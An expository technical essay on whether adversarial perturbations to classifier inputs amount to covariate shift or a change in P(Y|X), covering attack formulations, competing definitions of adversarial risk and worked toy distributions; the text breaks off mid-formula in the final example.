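# Do adversarial perturbations change P(Y|X)? Attacks as shifts of the joint distribution of features and labels

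## Distribution shift, adversarial attacks and the label of a perturbed input

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a trained model err. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the pixel values of an ImageNet photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The photograph shows a panda, according to the caption in *Adversarial Examples* (2017), and the change was invisible to the human eye. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the altered copy a gibbon.

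There are two ways to label the altered picture. One is to copy the label of the original photograph, and the other is to show the altered picture to someone who never saw the original and record what they call it. For a change this small, both methods give "panda". They may disagree if the change is larger or the original photograph is ambiguous.

The data used to train and test a classifier come from a joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y, and an attack replaces that distribution with another. The attack may change only the distribution of inputs, P(X), or it may also change P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input. Whether P(Y|X) changes determines whether a robustness score, which is meant to count how often a model still gives the right label under attack, compares the model's output with the right label. It also determines which label a conformal prediction set (a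 set of labels built to contain the true one with a chosen probability) has to contain. The guarantee behind such sets is already fragile because it relies on exchangeability, a condition that distribution shift often violates, as Qian and Xing (2025) point out in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*.

### How a joint distribution can shift

Let P be the clean distribution, meaning the joint distribution of inputs and labels before any attack. The product rule of probability splits it in two ways:

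P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Any joint distribution factors exactly as P(X)P(Y|X), which corresponds to drawing an input and then a label for it, and as P(Y)P(X|Y), which corresponds to drawing a label and then an input to match. In the standard kinds of distribution shift, one factor changes while the other stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but a pedestrian still has the same label.

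Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients have the disease, but in January the model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but the lungs of patients who have it look the same as before.

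Label shift usually changes P(Y|X) too. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose only input is whether the patient coughs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everybody else does. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0999), just under 1%. If 5% have it, the probability is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. The right prediction for a cough changes even though the symptoms of the disease do not. The exception is a label that the input fully determines. D2L's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online machine learning textbook, notes that the covariate shift assumption also holds in that case.

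P(Y|X) can also change by itself, with P(X) fixed. The usual name for this is concept shift, and D2L illustrates it with the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States: the same drink in the same glass gets a different word. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) makes the fixed P(X) part of the definition. An attack moves inputs, so this strict version will rarely fit it. The useful term for attacks is joint shift: a change in the joint distribution in which P(Y|X) changes too, whatever happens to P(X). (The literature sometimes uses the words more loosely. The "factorizable joint shift" in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) is any shift where the ratio of the new density to the old one is a function of X times a function of Y, and pure covariate shift qualifies.)

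### What the attacker computes

Without a limit on the perturbation, an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. The limit is the perturbation radius ε, the largest distance the attacker may move an input in a chosen norm. The permitted inputs form a ball of radius ε around the original. In the ℓ∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so ε = 0.007 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.007 at once.

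Within the ball the attacker looks for the worst point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the problem for an input x with label y as

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y. Exact solutions are usually out of reach for a neural network, so attackers approximate. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

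x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss, and the attacker moves each pixel by ε in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small steps have such a large effect. If the model has n weights of average size m, the step changes its output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Projected gradient descent, the stronger attack that Mądry and colleagues favour, repeats smaller steps of the same kind and moves the result back into the ε-ball whenever it leaves.

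All of these formulas contain y because the attacker needs the label to know which answer to push the model away from. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) explicitly assumes that the adversary knows both the classifier and the label of each data point. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) includes a definition in which an adversary is a collection of perturbed input distributions, one for each label. So an attack can move two data points with the same x and different labels to different inputs.

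There is experimental evidence that an adversarial perturbation can carry information about the label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that models trained on fast-gradient-sign examples classified such examples much more accurately than clean images, which would be unexpected if the perturbation only made classification harder. This effect, called "label leaking" in the paper, vanished when the attack did not use the true label. Presumably the models had learned to infer y from the perturbation.

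### Two labels for one perturbed input

A perturbed input x' needs a label before anyone can use it to evaluate or train a model. The carried-over label is the label of the original input x. The reassigned label is the one that people, or the true labelling rule, give to x' itself. If c is the true labelling rule and each input has one true label, the carried-over label is c(x) and the reassigned label is c(x').

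The attack objective and adversarial training, the defence in which a model trains on attacked inputs, both use the label carried over from the original input. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to a procedure that requests labels for new points, except that "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" replaces the human.

Copying the label is harmless if c(x) = c(x') for every perturbation that the radius allows, which is called the label-preservation assumption. The argument for it is usually based on the size of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not change its answer when the perturbation is smaller than the precision of the sensor, but they claim this only for problems with well-separated classes. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used a far larger radius of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They justified this on the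 grounds that each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits without difficulty. Both arguments are reasonable for particular datasets and radii, but neither automatically applies to other datasets.

Some authors make the assumption true by definition. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, count x' as an adversarial example only if it has the same ground-truth class as x. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) similarly points out that a small perturbation can change the true label, in which case it should perhaps not count as adversarial. These definitions do not constrain the attack itself, because the maximisation above contains no term that checks c(x'). An algorithm that solves it will return a label-changing perturbation whenever that gives the highest loss.

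The common description of attacks as covariate shift also relies on this assumption. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) classifies attacks this way because adversarial examples lie far from the training distribution, but that concerns P(X) and does not show whether P(Y|X) changes. *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (2022) makes the assumption more explicit by studying adversarial changes to the input distribution with the Bayes optimal model held fixed, which it presents as following a tradition. This is a modelling choice, so the paper is not evidence that real attacks leave labels unchanged.

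The assumption is hard to check because a perturbed input may be one that the clean distribution never produces. The altered panda is an example. Petersen and Zech, whose own version turns a panda into a wombat, observe that the result is a noise-corrupted copy and no longer a photograph, so it falls outside the set of inputs that the data distribution covers. P(Y|X) has no definite value at such a point. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) finds that existing measures of change in P(Y|X) are ill-defined when the old and new distributions cover different inputs. It instead pairs old inputs with new ones by optimal transport, which matches the two input distributions with the least total movement, and compares the label probabilities across each pair. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) develops the same idea.

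An attack pairs each perturbed input x' with the original x, but it does not supply a label for x'. Theoretical work gets this label from an oracle, an idealised judge that gives the true label of any input, including inputs that never occur naturally. Petersen and Zech use a "ground-truth classifier", which represents how a human would classify any possible input and has an extra value for images that show nothing relevant. They distinguish it from the Bayes classifier, which picks the most probable label under the true P(Y|X), because P(Y|X) does not specify a label for a corrupted image of a panda, although a human can still label it.

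### Three definitions of an adversarial error

If a perturbed input can have two labels, "the model got it wrong" is ambiguous. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by asking what each one compares with h(x'), the model's output on the perturbed input:

- Prediction change: h(x') ≠ h(x). The model's answer differs from its own earlier answer.
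- Corrupted instance: h(x') ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the carried-over label.
- Error region: h(x') ≠ c(x'). The answer differs from the reassigned label.

A parcel example shows the difference between them. Suppose the true rule c is that a post office charges the heavy rate from 0.50 kg upwards. A parcel weighs 0.45 kg, the perturbation radius is 0.10 kg, and an attacker adds 0.10 kg. The carried-over label is "light" and the reassigned label is "heavy". We can then compare three classifiers that differ only in the lowest weight they classify as "heavy".

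| Classifier's threshold | Answer at 0.45 kg | Answer at 0.55 kg | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 kg | light | heavy | error | error | no error |
| 0.60 kg | light | light | no error | no error | error |
| 0.40 kg | heavy | heavy | no error | error | no error |

The classifier with the 0.50 kg threshold applies the true rule to every parcel, yet two of the definitions count it as an error when its output correctly changes for the heavier parcel. The 0.60 kg classifier undercharges for the heavier parcel, but the same two definitions count no error. The 0.40 kg classifier is wrong before the attack and right afterwards, which only the corrupted-instance definition counts as an error.

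The table covers a single perturbed point, whereas Diochnos and colleagues define a classifier's risk as the probability of drawing an input whose ball contains at least one offending point. Checking the whole ball doesn't change the results for the 0.50 kg and 0.60 kg classifiers, but it does for the 0.40 kg one. That classifier misclassifies the original parcel, and removing 100 grams would flip its prediction, so this input adds to its risk under all three definitions.

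If perturbations preserve the true label, so that c(x) = c(x') throughout the ball, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions are equivalent. Diochnos and colleagues call this condition "truth proximity". If the model was also right on the original input, the prediction-change definition is equivalent to the other two. Diochnos and colleagues consider both conditions plausible for images that look alike to people, but not in general.

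The definitions also disagree in cases that weren't constructed to make them disagree. Diochnos and colleagues worked out the definitions for inputs that are random strings of bits and for rules that output 1 only when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule depends on 2 bits and the learned rule on 20. Under their formula for prediction change, an attacker must flip about 10 bits on average to change the learned rule's output, which suggests the rule is robust. Under the error-region definition, their upper bound is 3 bits. Flipping at most 2 bits makes the true rule output 1, while the learned rule, which requires 20 ones, almost always still outputs 0.

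The definitions differ partly in purpose. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) says that the risk based on the carried-over label measures how sensitive the output is to corruption, while the risk based on the reassigned label measures how well the model fits the truth on corrupted inputs. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, as Diochnos and colleagues describe it, combines the two in a stricter definition that counts an error only when the model disagrees with both labels.

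Diochnos and colleagues argue for the error-region definition as the default because only it guarantees that the model is wrong about x'. It is hard to measure, though, since it requires c(x'), the true label of x'. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) compares the same three definitions and chooses the corrupted-instance one, noting that perturbed points usually come without labels. Diochnos and colleagues would accept that definition as an approximation when c(x') is unavailable. Its accuracy depends on how often x and x' have the same label.

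## What an attack does to the joint distribution

An attack with carried-over labels is a map T that takes an input x and its label y and returns a perturbed input T(x, y) within distance ε of x. The perturbed input keeps the label y. If (X, Y) is drawn from the clean distribution P, the attacked distribution P' is the distribution of (T(X, Y), Y).

Since every data point keeps its label, the class proportions P(Y) stay the same, and only the inputs within each class move. Write π_y for the proportion of class y, p_y for the density of its inputs before the attack and p'_y for their density afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the label probabilities at a point x':

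before: P(y | x') = π_y p_y(x') / Σ_k π_k p_k(x')

after: P'(y | x') = π_y p'_y(x') / Σ_k π_k p'_k(x')

After the attack, P'(y|x') is the share of data points at x' that have label y. It equals P(y|x') only if the ratio between the class densities at x' is the same before and after the attack, which the definition of an attack does not guarantee.

*TAFFY* (2026), a paper about a machine learning model for tables, uses the term "conditional shift" for a change that moves the features within each class and keeps the class proportions fixed. The paper notes that this changes p(y|x). It generates covariate shift differently, by giving more weight to data points near a randomly chosen centre. This leaves p(y|x) unchanged because the weights depend only on the features. Reweighting data points changes how much data there is at each location, while moving them also changes the mix of labels there.

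Some attacks only select inputs and don't perturb them. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) describes an attacker who submits ordinary test images until the classifier gets one wrong, then submits that image every time afterward. With a 2% error rate, the search takes about 50 images on average, and the classifier gets about 99.5% of the first 10,000 submissions wrong. If each image has one true label, this is pure covariate shift.

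For attacks that move inputs, a theorem ties the damage directly to P'(Y|X). Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, writes the attacked conditional for two classes as class 1's share of the displaced probability mass at each point. According to the theorem, which Frank takes from earlier work, the lowest error that any classifier can achieve under attack, counted against carried-over labels, equals the largest Bayes error (the error of the Bayes classifier) that the attacker can create by moving each class by at most ε. The worst attack on the best possible classifier therefore works by making the classes overlap, so that the input no longer determines the label. If the clean labels were deterministic and the lowest achievable error under attack is above zero, this attack gives some inputs two labels where the true rule allows one.

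### An attacker who ignores the label

Now let the attacker use a map T(x) that depends on the input alone. An attacker who doesn't know the true label could, for example, push the model away from its own current prediction. The attacked conditional then has a simpler form:

P'(y | x') = P(Y = y | T(X) = x') = E[ P(y | X) | T(X) = x' ]

The first equality is the definition. The second holds because T(X) is computed from X, so given X, the perturbed input adds no information about Y. The label probability at x' after the attack is therefore an average of the clean label probabilities at the points that T maps to x'. The clean value P(y|x') describes the inputs that were originally at x', which the attack has probably moved elsewhere.

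If T maps different inputs to different points, the average has a single term and P'(y|x') = P(y|T⁻¹(x')). An attack that adds the same δ to every input therefore gives P'(y|x') = P(y|x' − δ), which shifts the label probabilities by δ. They stay the same at x' only if the original label probabilities at x' and x' − δ are equal.

Attackers have little reason to move inputs in directions that leave P(Y|X) unchanged. If a model reproduces P(Y|X) exactly and is trained with the usual logarithmic loss, −log P(y|x), the gradient of the loss points in the direction in which P(y|x) falls fastest. An attacker who follows it therefore moves inputs to where their label is less probable. Real models are not exact, and much of the interest in adversarial examples comes from directions that affect the model's predictions but not people's judgments. But a better model does not necessarily bring the attack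 closer to covariate shift.

The change in P(y|x) is limited when the attacker ignores the label. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) defines, for each point z, the set of inputs that an attacker could perturb to z. The average above is over members of this set, so P'(y|z) lies between the lowest and highest values of P(y|x) within it. If P(y|x) changes by at most L per unit of distance, an attack of radius ε changes it by at most Lε. The attack is therefore approximately covariate shift when the radius is small and the label probabilities vary slowly.

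No such limit exists for an attacker who uses the label. Suppose both labels have probability 1/2 everywhere in some region, so that L is zero there. The attacker pushes inputs with label 1 to the right and inputs with label 0 to the left. Afterwards, some places contain only label 1 and others only label 0. This makes labels easier to predict from the inputs, which an attacker who ignores the label can never do. The "label leaking" effect from the previous section seems to arise the same way, since the models there apparently used the perturbation to predict the label.

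### The same attack with reassigned labels

Suppose we discard Y after the attack and label x' afresh according to the true P(Y|X). The attacked distribution is now

P'(x', y) = P'(x') P(y | x')

and its conditional is the clean one by definition. The perturbed inputs are exactly the same as before, but the attack is now pure covariate shift.

Reassigning labels after an attack can change the class proportions. If someone adds 100 grams to every parcel at the post office, the share labelled "light" stays the same if parcels keep their old labels and falls if they are relabelled by their new weight. Carrying labels over guarantees a fixed P(Y), and reassigning them guarantees a fixed P(Y|X). *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2023) lists both as assumptions of covariate shift, which is stricter than the usual definition. An attack is certain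 to meet both only when the two labelling methods give the same labels.

Which method is right depends on what the label describes. Some labels describe the input itself, such as what a picture shows or whether a review is favourable. These are better assigned by judging x' afresh. Other labels record a fact about the input's source, which editing the input doesn't change. For example, a patient still has pneumonia after someone alters the X-ray. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) pairs each perturbed flow of network traffic with its original label. This seems correct for the task, because an intruder's traffic is malicious even when it looks harmless. The change in P(Y|X) is then real, not an artefact of copying labels without checking them. Traffic with those features used to be mostly benign, and now a larger share of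 it is malicious.

*Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* considers only models of the label given the input, and it holds P(Y|X) fixed throughout. It notes, however, that in models that generate the input from the label, P(Y|X) could shift when an adversary perturbs the inputs.

### When the two readings agree

Suppose labels are deterministic, so that Y = c(X). If no allowed perturbation crosses the true class boundary (the label-preservation assumption), then the two attacked distributions are identical and the attack is covariate shift whichever way we label. Conversely, if an attack moves a positive share of the data across the boundary, the carried-over labels of those points differ from the values of c at their new locations, so P(Y|X) has changed.

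*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* states a similar requirement as a "margin condition": with probability one, the Bayes classifier must give the same answer for a randomly drawn input and every point within distance ε of it. The paper considers training that minimises ordinary error plus a weighted penalty for adversarial errors, which are judged against the original label. Under the margin condition, this training still produces a Bayes classifier. Without the condition, the result may not be a Bayes classifier, because the training objective penalises the model for changing its answer where the correct answer changes. The paper also proposes restricting the attacker to perturbations that leave the reference label unchanged, which makes the margin condition unnecessary.

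The margin condition constrains only the most probable label, so it does not guarantee that P(Y|X) stays the same when labels are random. Suppose an attacker who ignores labels moves inputs with a 90% chance of label 1 to a point where the chance was 60%. The probability of label 1 at that point rises, although the Bayes classifier predicts 1 in both places. This kind of attack leaves the Bayes classifier unchanged, because an average of probabilities above one half is also above one half. An attacker who uses the label can change the Bayes classifier too. For example, if label 1 has probability 60% throughout a region, the attacker can move every input labeled 1 out of one half of the region, which makes 0 the best prediction in that half.

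An attack can change P(Y|X) even if every data point keeps its label, because P(Y|X) at a given location depends on which data points are there. Suppose that, of the people who write a handwritten digit with a particular ambiguous shape, 60% mean a 4 and 40% mean a 9. An attacker slightly darkens one corner pixel, but only on the 4s. Each digit is still what its writer meant, and a reader would be as undecided about the darkened version as about the original. However, all the attacked digits with a dark corner are 4s, so the probability of a 4 given that image has gone from 0.6 to 1. Asking people to relabel the images would not reveal this change, because the digit looks the same to them.

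An attack can leave P(Y|X) unchanged even when labels are random. For example, an attacker who ignores the label could move inputs only along directions in which P(y|x) is constant, such as by tinting photographs whose colour has no bearing on the label. More generally, an attack that ignores the label leaves P(Y|X) unchanged if the average E[P(y|X) | T(X) = x'] equals P(y|x'). An attack chosen to raise a model's loss would meet this condition only by coincidence.

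*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* points out that a classifier can have zero error against carried-over labels only if the regions where the two classes naturally occur are at least 2ε apart, a condition that depends only on the natural data. If the regions are closer, an attacker can move an input from each class to the same point, which then receives both labels, so any classifier gets one of them wrong. The error-region definition, which uses the reassigned label, does not require this separation.

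If no perturbation crosses the true boundary, the classes must have this gap. But even when the classes have this gap, the true boundary can pass very close to one of them, and an attack can then move inputs across the boundary without reaching any input of the other class. We couldn't tell from data alone that the true labels had changed, because there are no natural inputs in that region to compare with.

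### Where natural data never fall

P(Y|X) is a ratio of two densities that are both zero where natural inputs never occur, as with the noisy panda, so it is undefined there. If an attack moves inputs to such a region, P alone does not determine whether P(Y|X) has changed.

Careful definitions of these terms include this restriction. *TAFFY* limits its claim that p(y|x) is unchanged to the support of the shifted distribution, the region where its inputs occur. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* defines a Bayes classifier only on the support of P, so two classifiers can both be Bayes optimal and still disagree about every perturbed image outside that support.

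*Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* illustrates the problem with natural inputs that lie in a linear subspace of a larger space. In the classification version, the true probability of label 1 is a logistic function of ⟨x, θ*⟩, where θ* is a fixed weight vector. Data from the subspace determine only the component of θ* that lies in it. The adversary then moves inputs out of the subspace. This leaves P(Y|X) unchanged only because the setting defines it by the same formula across the whole space. Someone with only the original data could not check that the formula holds outside the subspace.

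*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) estimated how probable adversarial images are under the distribution of natural data. It trained a PixelCNN, a generative model that assigns a probability to every image, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, then attacked a classifier with 92% accuracy, changing each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The PixelCNN typically gave adversarial images a likelihood several orders of magnitude lower than it gave clean ones. Random noise also pushed images out of the training distribution but didn't hurt accuracy in the same way, so leaving that distribution can't fully explain why attacks work.

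A low likelihood under a learned model does not imply zero density, so P(Y|X) may still be defined for many of these images. I doubt that this matters much in practice, since there would be almost no natural data near x' from which to estimate P(Y|X). In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) model attacks with a causal graph and assume that clean and perturbed inputs have the same support because perturbations are usually bounded. But bounded perturbations can still change the support. If the inputs fill an interval and an attacker shifts them all to the right by any amount, some of them end up outside it.

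A label oracle fills this gap. When labels are random, the oracle has to supply a probability for each label at each point, such as the share of annotators who would choose it, rather than a single class. Two reasonable oracles can agree on all natural data but disagree about x', in which case the same attack is covariate shift under one and joint shift under the other.

### Forbidding label changes in the transport cost

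Distributionally robust optimisation is a way of training a model for the worst distribution in some neighbourhood of P. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* quotes the version that is closest to adversarial attacks:

minimise over f the largest value of E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] among all Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ε

Here ℓ is the loss and W is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability mass to turn P into Q. For labelled data we must also decide what it costs to change a label. An attack with carried-over labels corresponds to an infinite cost:

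cost of moving (x, y) to (x', y') = ‖x − x'‖ if y = y', and ∞ otherwise

This only bans changing the label of a piece of mass while moving it, so P(Y|X) can still change. Any plan with a finite cost moves mass of class y to mass of class y. So Q has the same class proportions as P, and each class can move separately. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* uses this adversary, with one perturbed input distribution per label, and measures distance with W∞, the greatest distance that any of the mass has to travel.

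An attacker can still reverse P(Y|X) by swapping inputs. Suppose two equally common inputs, a and b, are less than ε apart, and a always has label 0 while b always has label 1. The attacker moves everything at a to b and everything at b to a. No label changes, no mass moves further than ε, and P(X) stays the same, but a now always has label 1 and b always has label 0. This is concept shift even in the strict sense that requires a fixed P(X), and the infinite cost does not rule it out.

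To get covariate shift, we have to constrain Q(Y|X) directly. *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* does this by letting the adversary choose only the input distribution and keeping the conditional fixed, so mass moved to x' gets a reassigned label drawn from P(Y|x'). The two formulations are easy to confuse because both describe an adversary who moves inputs within a Wasserstein ball and does not control the labels, but their worst cases differ unless the conditions for agreement hold.

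The type of Wasserstein distance also matters. Under W∞, the limit of ε applies to every data point, and *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* shows that an adversary who moves distributions then achieves the same risk as one who moves individual points. The proof uses the fact that the risk depends only on the joint distribution of x' and y. Other Wasserstein distances limit an average, and the paper finds that this makes the distribution-moving adversary more powerful for the same ε, since it can move a few points far and leave the rest in place. So a margin of ε around the class boundary keeps ordinary attacks from crossing it but doesn't protect P(Y|X) when ε limits only the average.

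### How the literature has described the shift

The covariate-shift view was already explicit in 2017, when Song and colleagues hypothesised that adversarial examples fool classifiers "mainly due to covariate shift". They compared the situation to training a model on MNIST digits and testing it on photographs of house numbers. The comparison assumes that the perturbation preserves the label, just as a 7 on a house is still a 7. Their likelihood measurements support a change in P(X) but do not test whether P(Y|X) changes.

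Their defence doesn't settle the matter either. It searches near the attacked image for a more probable one and classifies that instead, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack from 32% to 70%. But if an attack has shifted both P(X) and P(Y|X), moving the inputs back repairs both. Song and colleagues also warn that a large search radius could change the meaning of the image, a concern that applies equally to the attacker's radius.

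A year later, the survey *Adversarial Examples* reported the covariate-shift interpretation and added that common remedies for covariate shift in deep networks do not help against adversarial examples. I think this is weak evidence against that interpretation, because a remedy can fail even if P(Y|X) is unchanged, when the inputs have moved to where there are no training data.

In 2019, Goodfellow described attacks more broadly, writing that most of them violate the "identical" part of machine learning's usual assumption that training and test examples come independently from an identical distribution. The attacked distribution comes from drawing a labelled example and then applying whichever meaning-preserving change most increases the loss against its original label. Under this description the joint distribution changes, but the description doesn't specify which of its factors, P(X) or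 P(Y|X), changes. Knowing that each input keeps its meaning isn't enough to determine this, as the digits with the dark corner show.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to the joint-shift view. In their causal graph, content and style both cause the image, but only content determines the label. Content and style are independent, but they become correlated when we condition on the image, because both caused it. The label is then correlated with style too, and a model can learn that correlation. The perturbation depends on the image, the label and the model's parameters, so Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can make the association between label and style, given the image, drastically different from the natural one. They write the attacked conditional separately as P_θ(Y|X̃), where X̃ is the perturbed input and θ stands for the model's parameters, so each model has its own attacked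 distribution.

They also assume that adversarial perturbations have no effect on human decisions. This is consistent with a change in P(Y|X), because a label-dependent perturbation can cause one without people noticing. They show that such a change is possible but do not measure how large it is for real attacks. The defence they derive penalises differences between the natural and attacked conditional distributions, and it resembles existing forms of adversarial training.

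In their survey, Li and colleagues classify attacks on language models as covariate shift, but they caution that gradient-based attacks may produce text whose label no longer matches what people perceive. This breaks the assumption of a fixed P(Y|X), so the shift becomes a joint one. In one mechanism they describe, which is specific to text, an attack adds a small perturbation to a word's numerical representation and then looks for the nearest real word, which may well mean something different. When it does, the perturbation has crossed the true boundary, and a human reader could see the change.

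More recent work tends to write down the joint distribution without saying which of its factors changes. Qian and Xing call an attack a prominent form of distribution shift and keep the original label for the perturbed input. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* does the same and tracks the change through the model's scores for that label. Frank gives the conditional distribution under attack explicitly, but uses it to bound how quickly adversarial training reduces the classification error.

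## Small distributions worked through by hand

### Two points on a line

Suppose every input of class −1 sits at −2 and every input of class +1 sits at +2, with equally many of each. An attacker with radius ε = 1 can move the classes no closer than −1 and +1. The sign of each perturbed input still matches its original label, so a classifier that predicts the sign makes no mistakes. If the true labelling rule is also the sign, this attack is pure covariate shift.

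At ε = 2 the attacker can move every input to 0. Half the data there have label +1 and half have label −1, so P'(Y=+1|X=0) is one half and every classifier gets half the data wrong. The change is abrupt, because at ε = 1.99 the attacker can bring the classes no closer than −0.01 and +0.01, where the sign of X still classifies every input correctly.

The true boundary need not be at zero. Suppose the true label is +1 only for inputs of 1.5 or more. An attacker with ε = 1 who moves the inputs from +2 to +1 changes their true label, so relabelling would put the whole dataset in class −1. The original labels still match the sign of every input, so a classifier that predicts the sign gets a perfect robustness score at ε = 1 even though half the labels are wrong.

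### Two overlapping classes

Most real classes overlap. Let the inputs of class y, where y is −1 or +1, follow a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1, and let the classes be equally common. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of label +1 at x:

log [P(+1|x) / P(−1|x)] = ½(x + 1)² − ½(x − 1)² = 2x

At x = 1 the log-odds are 2, so the probability is 0.88. The best classifier predicts the sign of x and is right 84% of the time.

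The attacker now moves every input a distance ε towards the other class, so x' = x − εy. The class means become 1 − ε and −(1 − ε), the spread stays the same, and the log-odds at x' become 2(1 − ε)x'. The last column of the table shows the same classifier's score on the same perturbed inputs, but with labels redrawn from the clean P(Y|X).

| ε | P'(Y=+1) at x' = 1 | Accuracy of the sign, carried-over labels | Accuracy of the sign, reassigned labels |
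|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 69% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 78% |
| 1.5 | 0.27 | 31% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 16% | 84% |

At ε = 1 both classes have the same distribution, so the input carries no information about the label. For ε > 1 the log-odds slope is negative, so a larger x' makes label +1 less likely.

At both ε = 0.5 and ε = 1.5, the inputs are an equal mixture of normal distributions centred on −0.5 and +0.5, so only the labels differ. At ε = 2 the two classes have swapped places, which leaves P(X) the same as before the attack but reverses P(Y|X). This is concept shift in the strict sense, and a monitor that checks only the inputs could not detect it. The classifier's accuracy on the inputs at ε = 2 is 16% or 84%, depending on which labels we use.

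A new classifier fitted to data from the ε = 1.5 attack predicts the opposite of the sign of x. It is right 69% of the time, as long as the attack stays the same. An attacker who learns of the new classifier can push inputs the other way, to x + 1.5y, and reduce its accuracy to 0.6%. The 69% is the classifier's accuracy on one attacked distribution and does not measure robustness.

The accuracy under attack doesn't determine how P(Y|X) has changed, either. An attacker with ε = 0.5 could move only the class +1 inputs between 0 and 0.5, shifting them left by 0.5, and the class −1 inputs between −0.5 and 0, shifting them right by 0.5. The sign classifier again falls to 69%. At x' = 1 the probability of label +1 is still 0.88, but at x' = −0.25 it has risen from 0.38 to 1, because class +1 inputs have moved in and the class −1 inputs have moved out. A classifier that learned this pattern would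 be right 93% of the time, which is better than any classifier can do on the clean data. The perturbation has leaked the label, as in the fast-gradient-sign experiments described earlier.

### The same classes, attacked without the label

Now suppose the attacker doesn't know y and pushes each input towards zero, against the classifier's prediction, so that x' = x − 0.5 · sign(x). Only inputs that started at 1.5 end up at x' = 1, and the clean probability of label +1 at 1.5 is 0.95. So P'(Y=+1|X=1) rises from 0.88 to 0.95, even though the attacker never used the label.

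The attack makes the label at x' = 1 more certain, because the inputs there came from further out, where the classes overlap less. Outside the band from −0.5 to 0.5, the attack adds 2ε = 1 to the log-odds of the label that matches the sign of x'. Inside the band, inputs come from both sides of zero and their labels mix. At x' = 0.25, for example, some inputs came from 0.75 and about as many from −0.25, and the probability of label +1 falls from 0.62 to 0.60.

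Overall, the mixing outweighs the gain in certainty. The sign classifier's accuracy drops from 84% to 78%, and no other classifier does better on these data. This fits the limits derived earlier for an attacker who ignores the label. Such an attacker can't make labels easier to predict. Since P(+1|x) changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance here, this attacker also can't change it by more than 0.25 anywhere, and the largest change is 0.15. The label-using attacker who moved only the inputs near zero changed it by 0.62 with the same radius.

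### One strong feature and many weak ones

In one dimension, the radius has to be a sizeable fraction of the distance between the classes to have much effect, but in many dimensions it can be smaller. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution to show this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

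When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. To get high accuracy, a classifier should rely on the weak features and mostly ignore the strong one.

An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 subtracts 0.06y from every weak feature. This shifts their means from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the classifier that uses the average is then right 0.1% of the time. A perturbation of this size has little effect on the strong feature, whose two values are 2 apart.

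The effect on P(Y|X) is easy to write down. Let x₁ be the strong feature and S the sum of the weak ones. The log-odds of label +1 are

before: 2.94 x₁ + 0.06 S

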